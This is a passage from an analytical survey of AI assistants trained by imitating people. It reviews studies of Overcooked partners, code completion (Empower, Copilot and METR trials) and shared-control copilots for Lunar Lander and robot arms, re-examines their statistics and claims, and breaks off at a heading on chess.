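Other 2026 studies with human participants used the same design. *Beyond Partner Diversity* compared three AI partners by having 30 participants play with them, some in teams of two people and one AI. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* did not tell participants which method had produced each partner and asked them to rate how well they had coordinated. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* also used three AI partners, in a burrito-making game where players could see only part of the kitchen.

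The cut-offs that Carroll and colleagues used to clean their recordings allow a rough check. Dividing them by three gives approximate solo scores for 400 steps, the length of PASD's training games. The table compares these estimates with the scores Ahmad and colleagues report for real people and for a cloned human proxy.

| Layout | One person alone (rough estimate) | Person with HiPT | Person with PASD | Clone with HiPT | Clone with PASD |
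|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 73 | 80 | 118 | 93 | 150 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 93 | 136 | 198 | 66 | 113 |
| Coordination Ring | 50 | 46 | 60 | 78 | 106 |
| Counter Circuit | 60 | 40 | 63 | 35 | 44 |
| Forced Coordination | 0 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 44 |

By this estimate, people gained a lot from PASD in the first two layouts and little in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. With HiPT, they may have done worse in Counter Circuit than they would have alone. The solo figures are approximate. Carroll and colleagues chose them to screen out bad games, and different people played in the two studies. Dividing a long game's score by three also slightly overstates the score for a game a third as long, because every game starts with empty pots. If Ahmad and colleagues' human games lasted longer than 400 steps, the solo scores should be higher and the uplift smaller. Still, the estimate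 shows that a method can beat its rival's score by more than half, as PASD did in Counter Circuit, while hardly improving on what a person scores alone.

### Clones as test partners

In the same table, PASD came out ahead of HiPT in every layout, whether the partner was a person or a clone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the new agent also came first with both cloned and real partners. Clones therefore seem useful in place of people for choosing between agents, at least when the difference between the agents is large.

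Clones are much less reliable for predicting the actual score. With PASD, the clone's score was 76% higher than people's in Coordination Ring and 43% lower in Asymmetric Advantages. With HiPT, the errors were in the same direction as with PASD in each layout. A difference in game length can't explain this, because it would push every score the same way. A clone's score with an assistant, minus a real person's score alone, would therefore be a poor estimate of uplift.

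Test clones are also trained on very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on games released by Carroll and colleagues, using only three to five for each layout. When Knott and colleagues trained agents with a mixture of clones and hand-written human models, the average score rose, most likely because the test partners were the same mixture. The agents did not clearly improve overall in tests of unusual situations.

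### Uplift over a pair of people

Replacing a human teammate with an AI is different from adding an AI to help someone who works alone. Carroll and colleagues give some evidence about replacement, since a person paired with their clone-trained agent sometimes outscored two people. But the human pairs were playing longer games, and the researchers used their scores at 400 steps, so the pairs may have tried less hard to finish a soup by then. The researchers expected this effect to be small.

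*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, though as a demonstration of its software. In Cramped Room, 18 pairs of people and 23 people partnered with a self-play agent each played 20 games. The pairs of people improved steadily, while the scores of people with the agent hardly changed. Which partner looks better can therefore depend on how many games people have played with their partner. McDonald and Gonzalez also did not assign people to the two groups at random.

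Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per game, far more than a person and the agent did. In this kitchen, the AI could do most of the work itself. Over the 20 games, people delivered a growing share of the soups, taking over the last step of the job from the agent, but the pair's total did not rise.

Conversely, a person can make up for an agent that contributes little. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured how often one player's action enabled a useful action by the other, such as putting an onion on the counter for the partner to add to a soup. It tested leading Overcooked agents with people and with learned human models, and consistently found few such exchanges. Teams with high scores did not necessarily cooperate more. A low count does not rule out uplift, because two cooks who work separately can still serve more soups than one. But where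 either player could do the whole job, the joint score alone can't show how much the agent added.

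## Code completion: which human text the assistant copies

A code completion tool predicts what a programmer will type next and shows the prediction in grey after the cursor. The programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. The model behind the tool first learns to imitate code that other programmers wrote. The pretrained Minecraft assistant also copied builders, but it placed its blocks without asking, whereas a programmer can reject a wrong suggestion before it enters the program.

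Some of the text a programmer types is what almost anyone would type at that point, and some depends on what she is trying to build. A developer training a completion model on recorded code has to decide how much of the text after the cursor the model should learn to produce.

### How much of the text to copy

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) compared several answers to that question in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained assistants on attempts at 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, including attempts that failed. A language model stood in for the human programmer. It wrote one attempt at each problem and later played the person receiving help. The assistant therefore learned from the same programmer it later helped, which is a closer match than a commercial tool would probably have.

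For each solution, the team picked a random point, showed the assistant everything before it, and used SFT to train the assistant to write what came next. The methods differed in how much of the following text they used:

- SFT-10 and SFT-20 used the next 10 or 20 tokens and then taught the assistant to stop.
- A third version used a random length between 1 and 30 tokens.
- Empower, the team's own method, used the longest continuation that a language model found predictable enough.

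Write *x* for the code so far and *y*₁…*y*ᵢ for the next *i* tokens that the programmer wrote. Empower chooses the largest *i* for which

−log₂ π̂(y₁…yᵢ | x) < η

Here π̂ is the probability that a language model gives to the whole continuation, and η is a threshold set by the designer. The condition is equivalent to π̂ > 2^(−η), a cut-off of about 0.80 for the η of 0.32 used in the simulations. To compute π̂, the team used the version of the assistant's model from before the extra training and gave it only the code, not the problem.

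Suppose a programmer has typed `for i in` and goes on to write `range(len(prices)):`, followed by a line that begins `if prices[i]`. With invented probabilities, the calculation runs as follows:

| Next token | Probability | Probability of everything so far | Running −log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| `len` | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
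| `prices` | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| `)):` | 0.97 | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| `if` (next line) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4.38 |

Empower trains the assistant to write `range(len(` and stop, because the programmer might want to loop over some other list. SFT-10 trains it to always write ten tokens, so in this example it continues to `if prices[i` and stops in the middle of a condition. To reproduce that text, the assistant has to guess which list the programmer wants and what she will do with it.

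Empower is named after empowerment, a measure of how much a person's next action affects what happens later. Empowerment can't be larger than the uncertainty about that action, and −log₂ of the action's probability is a rough estimate of that uncertainty. If the next few tokens are easy to predict, the programmer gives up little control by letting the assistant write them. But choices that are hard to predict don't always give her much control. Whether she calls a variable `total` or `result` may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, but Empower leaves that choice to her as well.

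The rule also avoids much of the hidden-goal problem, because a model that hasn't been given the task can assign high probability only to text that would fit most of the likely tasks.

### Results with a simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems. In each of at most 50 turns, the assistant suggested code without seeing the problem. The simulated programmer, which could see the problem, accepted or rejected the suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. A solution counted only if it passed every test. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the programmer, with standard errors between 1.4 and 2.1 points.

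| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 15.6 | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| SFT-10 | 10.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 |
| SFT-20 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| SFT, random length | 11.2 | 15.6 | 14.5 |
| Empower | 28.2 | 21.8 | 24.9 |

"Untrained" means without the team's extra training. The developers of these models had already trained them to follow instructions, using more than imitation.

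With Llama-3.1-8B, training the assistant to copy the worker's next 10 or 20 tokens cut the pass rate from 17.0% to about 10%, while Empower raised it to 28.2%. Empower also uses supervised learning on the worker's text, with no reward, so the difference came from which text the assistant learned to copy.

Suggestion length alone doesn't explain the result. SFT-10 did worse than the untrained model limited to ten tokens, and the simulated programmer accepted only 26% of its suggestions, compared with 54% of the untrained model's. This is probably because SFT-10 taught the assistant to keep writing past the point where it could predict what the programmer wanted. The programmer accepted only 32% of Empower's suggestions, but solved nearly twice as many problems with Empower as with that untrained model.

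Ordinary SFT did not always do harm. With Qwen3-14B, SFT-10 solved 16.5% of problems and the untrained model 16.1%, which is no real difference. The team repeated the experiment with a different programmer model, Gemma-3-27B-it, and at least one SFT version of each of the three assistant models did slightly better than the untrained version. The largest lead was 10.1% to 8.6%. Empower had the highest pass rate in all six combinations of assistant and programmer.

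The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over an SFT baseline, but the tables support a smaller figure. Averaged over the three assistants, the improvement over SFT-20 is 98% when the Llama model played the programmer and 117% when Gemma did. Only one assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, came close to 192%, improving by 191% over SFT-20 with the Llama programmer and by 184% over SFT-10 with the Gemma programmer.

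The simulation probably exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the simulated programmer could not change code once it was in the program. An accepted mistake stayed there, whereas a real programmer would delete it and lose only some time.

The tables also give no pass rate for the simulated programmer working alone, so we can't tell from them whether any assistant helped. If the programmer could solve 20% of the problems alone, Empower raised its pass rate and the untrained Llama assistant lowered it. If it could solve 35%, every assistant in the table lowered its pass rate. Comparing against that baseline would also need some care, because 50 turns of ten tokens limit a program to 500 tokens, and accepted suggestions raise the limit. Part of any gain could come from having room to finish longer programs.

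### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, either moving a player around a grid with lava squares or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked for 25 minutes without an assistant, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was Empower and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens.

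Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more (*p* = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, though that result could easily be due to chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 against 12.9).

Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. On average, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. People seem to have liked Empower because it interrupted them less, not because it wrote more of their code. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.0002 for the difference in acceptance rates. This is roughly the value you get by treating all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent, but they were shown to only 18 people, so the evidence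 is weaker than the *p*-value suggests.

The version people used was also much less cautious than the one in the simulations. After a pilot study, the team set η to 4, which lowers the cut-off from 0.80 to about 0.06. In the `for` loop example, this version would learn to complete the whole line and stop before `if`.

Nobody in the study used an SFT assistant, so the finding that ordinary copying can do harm comes only from simulated programmers. The 25 minutes without an assistant don't provide a useful baseline either, because they always came first and people then returned to a problem they had already worked on.

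### Finished code and unfinished code

Google trained its early code completion model on finished code in the company's repository, hiding the end of a line and some of the following lines for the model to fill in. It trained a later model on its engineers' editing history, recorded keystroke by keystroke. This history is closer to the code the tool has to complete in use, because a program in progress contains many half-written functions that never appear in the finished version. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes the later model but doesn't test the effect of the new training data separately.

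They did test the choice of training text for another tool, in which an engineer selects some code and types an instruction such as "add tests". The model had learned from code that engineers had reviewed and submitted. It tended to tidy up code nobody had asked it to change and to delete unfinished work, as one would expect from a model trained only on finished code.

When volunteers rejected a suggestion, they then recorded the edit they had wanted. Adding about 400 of these rewrites to the fine-tuning data raised the acceptance rate from 55% to 63% in a randomised comparison, even though the model had already been trained on a vast amount of code. Like DAgger, this method collects the right answers for situations where the model has made a mistake.

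These results compare one version of a tool with another. By March 2025, accepted completions made up 28.7% of the characters that Google engineers typed, pasted or accepted, but that share doesn't measure how much faster they worked.

### Trials with an unassisted group

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the first controlled trial of GitHub Copilot, which took place in May and June 2022. The researchers recruited 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript and earned more money for finishing faster. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The success rate was seven percentage points higher with Copilot, but the difference was not statistically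 significant.

At the time, Copilot ran on Codex, a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. This training was close to pure copying of human programmers. The task suited such a model particularly well because public code contains many simple web servers. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

Google's early completion model was also a clone, combined with a program that removed many suggestions that would not compile. In *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022) compared more than 10,000 engineers who had it with a control group and found that the time between builds and tests fell by 6%. That is much less than 55.8%, but it comes from three months of ordinary work instead of one exercise. They don't say how they chose the control group, and a shorter time between builds and tests doesn't mean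 that a project finishes sooner.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) assigned 243 people, mostly computer science students, to work without AI, with code completion or with a chatbot. Everyone had 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. The completion models were next-word predictors, although the name of one, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, suggests further training to follow instructions. None of the models received the task unless the programmer typed it in.

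People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. When the completion and chat versions of each model were combined, people using GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less (*p* = 0.04) and those using CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less (*p* = 0.12). Those using CodeLlama-7b, the smallest model, took 10 seconds more. No group completed significantly more tasks than the people working alone. An assistant that copies people poorly can therefore be useless even when its users are free to ignore it.

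The benefit also depended on the task. Assistance cut the time for rearranging data by 26% and for editing existing code by 17%, but people took 11% longer on algorithm puzzles with assistance. Ellis and colleagues trained and tested their assistants entirely on competitive programming problems, which are mostly algorithm puzzles.

Acceptance rates were again misleading. People accepted 5% of completions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% from CodeLlama-7b, but of the two, only the larger model saved time. Its accepted suggestions were also more likely to stay in the program.

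Later trials tested products that do more than complete code. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), 96 Google engineers worked with or without three AI features, and those who had them were about 21% faster, though the margin of error was wide. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, every study that extended the research to a broader group of programmers has found a smaller gain than the original 55% for Copilot. The largest peer-reviewed field experiment, in three organisations, found a gain roughly half that size, with less experienced developers gaining the most.

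The best-known negative result concerns highly experienced developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organisation METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers defined 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Defining the tasks first limited how far access to AI could change what counted as a task, but a task could still grow during the work. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, and the researchers found no clear evidence on whether this affected how long the tasks took.

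Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. In the Copilot trial, people underestimated their gain, putting it at 35%.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, so a model couldn't have learned them from text. An assistant trained to copy other programmers is least useful to developers in this position.

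The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained with rewards as well as by imitation, so the trial did not test a cloned assistant. They used the models through Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can edit files and run commands. The trial shows that training beyond imitation did not guarantee uplift in early 2025, but it can't show whether a pure clone would have done better or worse.

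Those models are now well out of date, and later estimates are more favourable. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who were in the first study took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (95% interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back tasks for the same reason. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. As people come to rely on an assistant, it becomes harder to measure how they would do without it.

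Surveys avoid this difficulty but depend on people's own estimates. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### When to make a suggestion

The people who used completion in Mozannar and colleagues' study complained that frequent suggestions broke their train of thought. They were three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for as one that appeared by itself. Empower teaches an assistant where to stop a suggestion but not when to start one, so it deals with only half of this problem.

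In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models decide when to step in. A small language model played a student and wrote out its reasoning on a problem. A teacher saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message. On 30 brain teasers, four language models acting as teachers interrupted in 94% of cases, on average about a quarter of the way through. Twenty-five people in the same role interrupted in 74% of cases, about three quarters of the way through. When the student would have reached the right answer alone, the models still interrupted 72% of the time and the people 37%.

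Early help can still be useful. Across mathematics, debugging and brain teasers, the models' messages turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of the cases where they interrupted, and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. When the models were shown the whole attempt and whether it was correct before deciding, they interrupted in 54% of cases instead of 90%, and their messages turned a right answer into a wrong one only 1.2% of the time. Much of the excess interruption therefore seems to come from lacking information about whether the student would succeed alone.

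Recorded code shows what a programmer typed next, but not whether she was stuck or would have welcomed an interruption. A recording of a human helper at least shows when the helper chose to wait. The people in this study waited much longer than the models did, but the comparison covers only when each stepped in and what each wrote, so it does not establish that waiting longer would help a programmer more.

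## Shared control: a copilot that corrects a pilot's actions

In shared control, a person (the pilot) steers a machine, and a program (the copilot) adjusts each command before the machine carries it out. The copilots in this section aren't given the pilot's destination, but they receive every command the pilot gives. Someone who keeps pushing right probably wants to go right, so the commands provide some information about the destination.

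Many of the tests use Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags move from game to game, and only the pilot knows where they are. The craft tips over easily, and beginners crash most of the time.

### How the diffusion copilot works

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, built a copilot from a diffusion model, the kind of model that many image generators use. It learns from worker demonstrations in which an expert lands the craft at many different places, with the landing place deleted from the recordings. Training repeats three steps:

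1. Take a recorded situation *s* and the expert's action *a*.
2. Pick one of 50 noise levels and mix random noise ε into the action: a_noisy = √ᾱ · a + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε. The number ᾱ is close to 1 at the lowest level and close to 0 at the highest.
3. Train the network to predict ε from the noisy action, the situation and the noise level.

A network that can predict the noise can also remove it a little at a time. If it starts from pure noise and goes through all 50 levels, it produces an action that an expert might have taken in that situation, so this is behavioural cloning with a different loss.

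In flight, the copilot starts from the pilot's command instead of pure noise. It adds noise up to a level the designer chose, uses the network to remove the noise, and sends the result to the thrusters. The noise ratio is the chosen level divided by 50. At a ratio of 0, the pilot has full control, and at 1, the pilot's command has no influence.

A simpler network that predicts one action by minimising squared error would do badly here, because it would learn to predict the average of people's actions. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (Yoneda, 2024) gives the example of some drivers steering left around an obstacle and others steering right, where the average is to drive straight into it. A diffusion model can learn both choices and pick one.

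### How much noise to add

Suppose that in a given situation experts push left and right equally often, with forces centered near −1 for left and +1 for right and a standard deviation of 0.2 around each. The pilot wants to land on the right but pushes too gently, at 0.5. The table shows what a perfectly trained copilot would do with this command.

| ᾱ | Chance of pushing right | Average push when it goes right | Average over all pushes |
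|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | nearly 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 92% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 65% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0 (only noise) | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With ᾱ at 0.90, the noisy command is 0.47 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. The command falls below zero about 7% of the time, and the copilot then usually pushes left. Otherwise the copilot strengthens the push to close to an expert's. With more noise, each push looks more expert but depends less on what the pilot wanted. In the bottom row of the table, the copilot is an ordinary clone that isn't given the goal, and it chooses a side at random.

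The last column rises and then falls, and success rates in the experiments followed the same pattern. In a simple game with a goal on each side, a simulated pilot whose target was always the left one reached it on its own in two of ten attempts. With moderate noise, it usually reached the left goal. With very high noise, the attempts split evenly between left and right.

### Results by type of pilot

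Yoneda and colleagues tested the copilot with five simulated pilots, playing 300 games with each. The expert pilot was a program that knew where to land. The noisy pilot was the same program with 30% of its actions replaced by random ones, and the laggy pilot repeated its previous action 85% of the time. Of the other two pilots, one did nothing and one acted at random. The noise ratio was 0.4.

| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
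|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 20.7% | 68.0% | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Laggy | 21.3% | 75.0% | 76.7% | 9.7% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 27.0% | 100% | 19.0% |
| Random | 0% | 25.0% | 100% | 19.3% |
| Expert | 77.7% | 78.7% | 12.3% | 8.0% |

Crashes include flying out of bounds. The copilot more than tripled the success of the two impaired pilots and made no real difference to the expert's. In a second task, where a robot arm pushes a block into one of two zones, the expert's success fell from 99.0% to 94.7% with the copilot, because it ran out of time in 5.3% of attempts instead of 1.0%. In a third task, flying to a target in the air, the expert's success rose from 49.3% to 55.0%.

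That last gain comes from how the team prepared the demonstrations. For these three tasks, they recorded the expert program instead of a person. They trained the program by trial and error with a reward, and threw away every recorded episode that failed. The copilot therefore copied a better pilot than the one it was helping. The copilot never received a reward, but someone had to write one to train the expert and had to know which episodes had succeeded.

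The copilot landed about one time in four when paired with a pilot that did nothing or acted at random, which is roughly how well it does without useful guidance. An impaired pilot alone landed about one time in five, and the two together landed about seven times in ten. The pair did better than either alone, which meets the stricter standard that Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy.

The results with people are less clear. Seventeen people practised and then played ten games with the copilot and ten without, not knowing which was which. In Lunar Lander they succeeded 1.8% of the time alone (three landings in 170) and 32.4% with the copilot, while crashes fell from 98.2% to 61.2%. In the flying task, success rose from 17.1% to 34.7%. The gains are large, but the 32.4% in Lunar Lander is only a little above the 27.0% that the copilot reached with a simulated pilot that did nothing. If the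 noise ratio was the same in both tests, much of the gain may have come from the copilot landing wherever it could, which was sometimes the right place.

In a test on a real robot arm, fourteen participants watched a video feed and used a game controller to place a disc on one of two posts. They were already competent alone, succeeding 89% of the time. With the copilot they succeeded every time, and the average attempt shortened from 209 steps to 144.

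### Stepping in only when it helps for every goal

A fixed noise ratio changes every command, including good ones. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) kept Yoneda's copilot but added a rule for when it may act, and called the combination Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA).

The rule needs a value function Q(*s*, *a* | *g*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* when the goal is *g*. The copilot's action a_c replaces the pilot's action a_p only if

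Q(s, a_c | g) > Q(s, a_p | g) for every possible goal g

Suppose the craft can land on the left, in the middle or on the right. It is tipping over, and the pilot's command has values of 10, 15 and 20 for the three places, while the copilot's action has values of 60, 65 and 55. The copilot takes over, because its action is better wherever the pilot wants to land. Later the pilot pushes hard to the right, with values of 30, 40 and 80, while the copilot's action has values of 70, 75 and 60. The pilot's command stands, because it is better for landing on the right, and the pilot may be aiming there.

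Like code completion tools, a copilot needs a way to determine when to step in. McMahan and colleagues trained an expert program by trial and error, as Yoneda's team had, and recorded 10 million of its actions for their copilot, IDA, to imitate. They also kept the value function that the program had learned from its reward, and IDA uses it to determine when to intervene.

The value function assumes that the expert program will fly the craft from the next step on, so a beginner's command may look acceptable because an expert could recover from it, even if the beginner could not. The rule could then leave the beginner in control for too long.

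### What the guarantee covers

McMahan and colleagues give two lower bounds on how well the pair performs. Write J for the expected total reward, with π_I for the pair, π_p for the pilot alone and π_c for the copilot acting at every step:

J(π_I) ≥ J(π_p) − β · R · (γ / (1 − γ))² · D

J(π_I) ≥ J(π_c) − (1 − β) · R · (γ / (1 − γ))² · D

Here β is roughly the share of steps on which the copilot intervenes, R is the range of the reward at a single step, γ is the discount on later rewards, and D measures how much the pilot's and copilot's choices differ, from 0 to 2. If the pilot is nearly perfect, the copilot almost never intervenes, so β is close to 0 and the first bound implies that the pair does at least as well as the pilot. If the pilot is very poor, β is close to 1 and the pair does at least as well as the copilot.

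The bounds are too loose to be useful between these extremes. With a discount of 0.99, the squared term is 9,801, but the total reward can vary by at most 100R. When D is 1, the first bound guarantees nothing once the copilot intervenes on more than about 1% of steps. The paper's claim that this kind of assistance does not degrade human performance is therefore much broader than the theorem behind it.

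The proof of the second bound also has a gap, because it assumes that whenever the copilot holds back, the pilot's action is at least as good for every goal. In the example above, the copilot held back although its action was better for the left and middle places. The result for very poor pilots still holds, because a copilot that almost always steps in is in effect flying the craft. The guarantees also depend on an accurate value function. The team found that the function's estimates were poor in unfamiliar situations unless the expert had trained from randomly chosen starting points.

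### Eight people at the controls

The practical results are stronger than the theory. In simulation, an expert pilot landed every time alone or with IDA, but 93.3% of the time with the always-active copilot. In a second task, reaching a precise point with a two-jointed arm, a noisy pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone, 3.3 with IDA and none with the always-active copilot. McMahan and colleagues suggest that this copilot could not infer the exact target from the pilot's actions.

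They then recruited eight people who had never played Lunar Lander. Each person played 90 games alone, 90 with the always-active copilot at a noise ratio of 0.2, and 90 with IDA. The games came in blocks of 30, and the players did not know which setup they were using.

| | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
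| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The always-active copilot crashed least, but in more than a quarter of games it either never landed or came down in the wrong place. IDA crashed a little more often but almost always let the pilot reach the target. IDA intervened mostly at the start, when the game gives the craft a random shove, and just before touchdown. Participants rated IDA above the always-active copilot for ease, control and how much their own inputs mattered (*p* < 0.01). They rated their inputs as mattering about as much with IDA as when flying alone.

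The unassisted baseline was 14.0% in this study and 1.8% in Yoneda's. One likely reason for the difference is practice, since these participants played 90 games alone and Yoneda's played about 20. How much the copilot helps depends on how long people have had to learn, and neither study shows how much it would still help once they could fly well.

In McMahan's simulations, a program that was given the landing place succeeded every time, so a pilot who could click on the right spot would have no reason to share control. These copilots are most useful when the goal is hard to state or the pilot may change it on the way.

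### Copilots trained with a reward

The earlier approach was to train the copilot by trial and error. In Reddy, Dragan and Levine's *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the copilot learns a value for each action, discards the bad ones, and takes the remaining action closest to the pilot's command. At the setting used with people, it discarded actions that scored below 40 on a scale from 0 for the worst available action to 100 for the best, so it left any command scoring at least 40 unchanged. The reward had a fixed part, which penalised speed and tilt, and a part that depended on whether the pilot had reached the goal.

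Twelve people played 30 games alone and 30 with this copilot, on a version of Lunar Lander with sturdier legs. Each of them landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. When Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot alone, it crashed less often than the human-copilot pairs but also succeeded less often, because it had no information about where to land. In a small trial with a real drone, four people had to land on a pad with the camera pointing at a particular object, and the pairs again succeeded more often than the people or the copilot alone.

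Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained a copilot to add a correction to the pilot's command. The copilot had to keep the correction as small as possible while earning enough of a reward for not crashing, and the reward did not depend on where the pilot landed. It practised with models trained to copy recordings of nine beginners, so the recordings were used to model the person being helped, as in Laidlaw's best Minecraft assistant.

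On their own, the clones landed successfully in 0.3% of games and crashed in 99.6%. With the copilot, they crashed in 1.5% but still landed on target in only 0.3%. Yet 16 people flying with the same copilot succeeded about 90% of the time, significantly more than they did alone. A copilot can evidently learn which mistakes to expect even from a clone that can't steer reliably to the target. In a harder drone task, only seven of 16 people improved their success rate significantly. The copilot often overrode them to steady the drone, and they ran out of time.

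This approach needs a reward for training the copilot and a simulated pilot for it to practise with. Yoneda's method was meant to avoid both. IDA brings back a learned value function but still needs no simulated pilot.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the Overcooked studies, studies of shared control usually have people work alone as well. *SAPS* (2026) compares unassisted control with help from a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Fourteen people attempted each of four robot-arm tasks three times alone and three times with each of three ways of combining their commands with the model's.

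A UCLA team that includes McMahan has applied copilots to brain–computer interfaces, which translate brain signals into commands. Signals recorded from outside the skull are very noisy, so the user resembles an extreme version of the noisy pilot. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) reports in its abstract, reprinted by Special Education Today, that a participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the unassisted rate. With the copilot, the participant also used a robot arm to move blocks (four of them, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025), which the participant could not do at all without it. Because these results come from a single participant, they show that such an uplift is possible but not how common it would be.

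Yoneda's and McMahan's copilots learned from programs how to land. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two diffusion copilots for fine assembly work. One copied people, using less than five minutes of recordings of them operating a robot arm, which the team expanded by shifting the recorded movements. The other copied 2,000 successful runs by a near-expert program. The team also trained a third copilot by trial and error to add corrections. The table shows average progress through two of the three tasks in simulation. The "person-like" pilot replays noisy pieces of the recorded human commands.

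| Copilot | Gear, person-like pilot | Nut, person-like pilot | Gear, expert pilot | Nut, expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 16% | 99% | 61% |
| Cloned from people | 66% | 0% | 62% | 1% |
| Cloned from the program | 95% | 27% | 94% | 28% |
| Trained with a reward | 100% | 81% | 98% | 74% |

The copilot cloned from people made performance worse with all five simulated pilots in all three tasks. The one cloned from the program helped the person-like pilot but held the expert back, most of all in threading a nut, which needs a steady rotation under contact. These results show that pulling commands towards typical behaviour is harmful when that behaviour is poor. A copilot may still be able to learn from human recordings, since five minutes is very little data and the people struggled with the tasks themselves.

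Only the reward-trained approach was tested with people. Twelve beginners meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. Both groups alternated between working alone and with the copilot. They succeeded more often with it in all three tasks, by up to 30% in nut threading, and generally finished faster.

Sha and colleagues then used the sessions to train a robot to work alone. They took equal numbers of successful gear recordings made with and without the copilot and trained a clone on each set. The clone trained on assisted recordings inserted the gear in nine of 20 attempts, while the one trained on unassisted recordings failed every time. The unassisted recordings were harder to copy because they contained more abrupt corrections and accidental contacts.

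## Chess: how a model can outplay the people it copied

The most helpful cloned copilots had learned from programs that flew better than the people the copilots assisted. An assistant trained on recordings of ordinary people has no such program to learn from, so it matters whether a model can outperform everyone it copied. Chess is a good place to test this because ratings put people and programs on one scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% against them, counting a draw as half a win.

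### Models trained on weaker players

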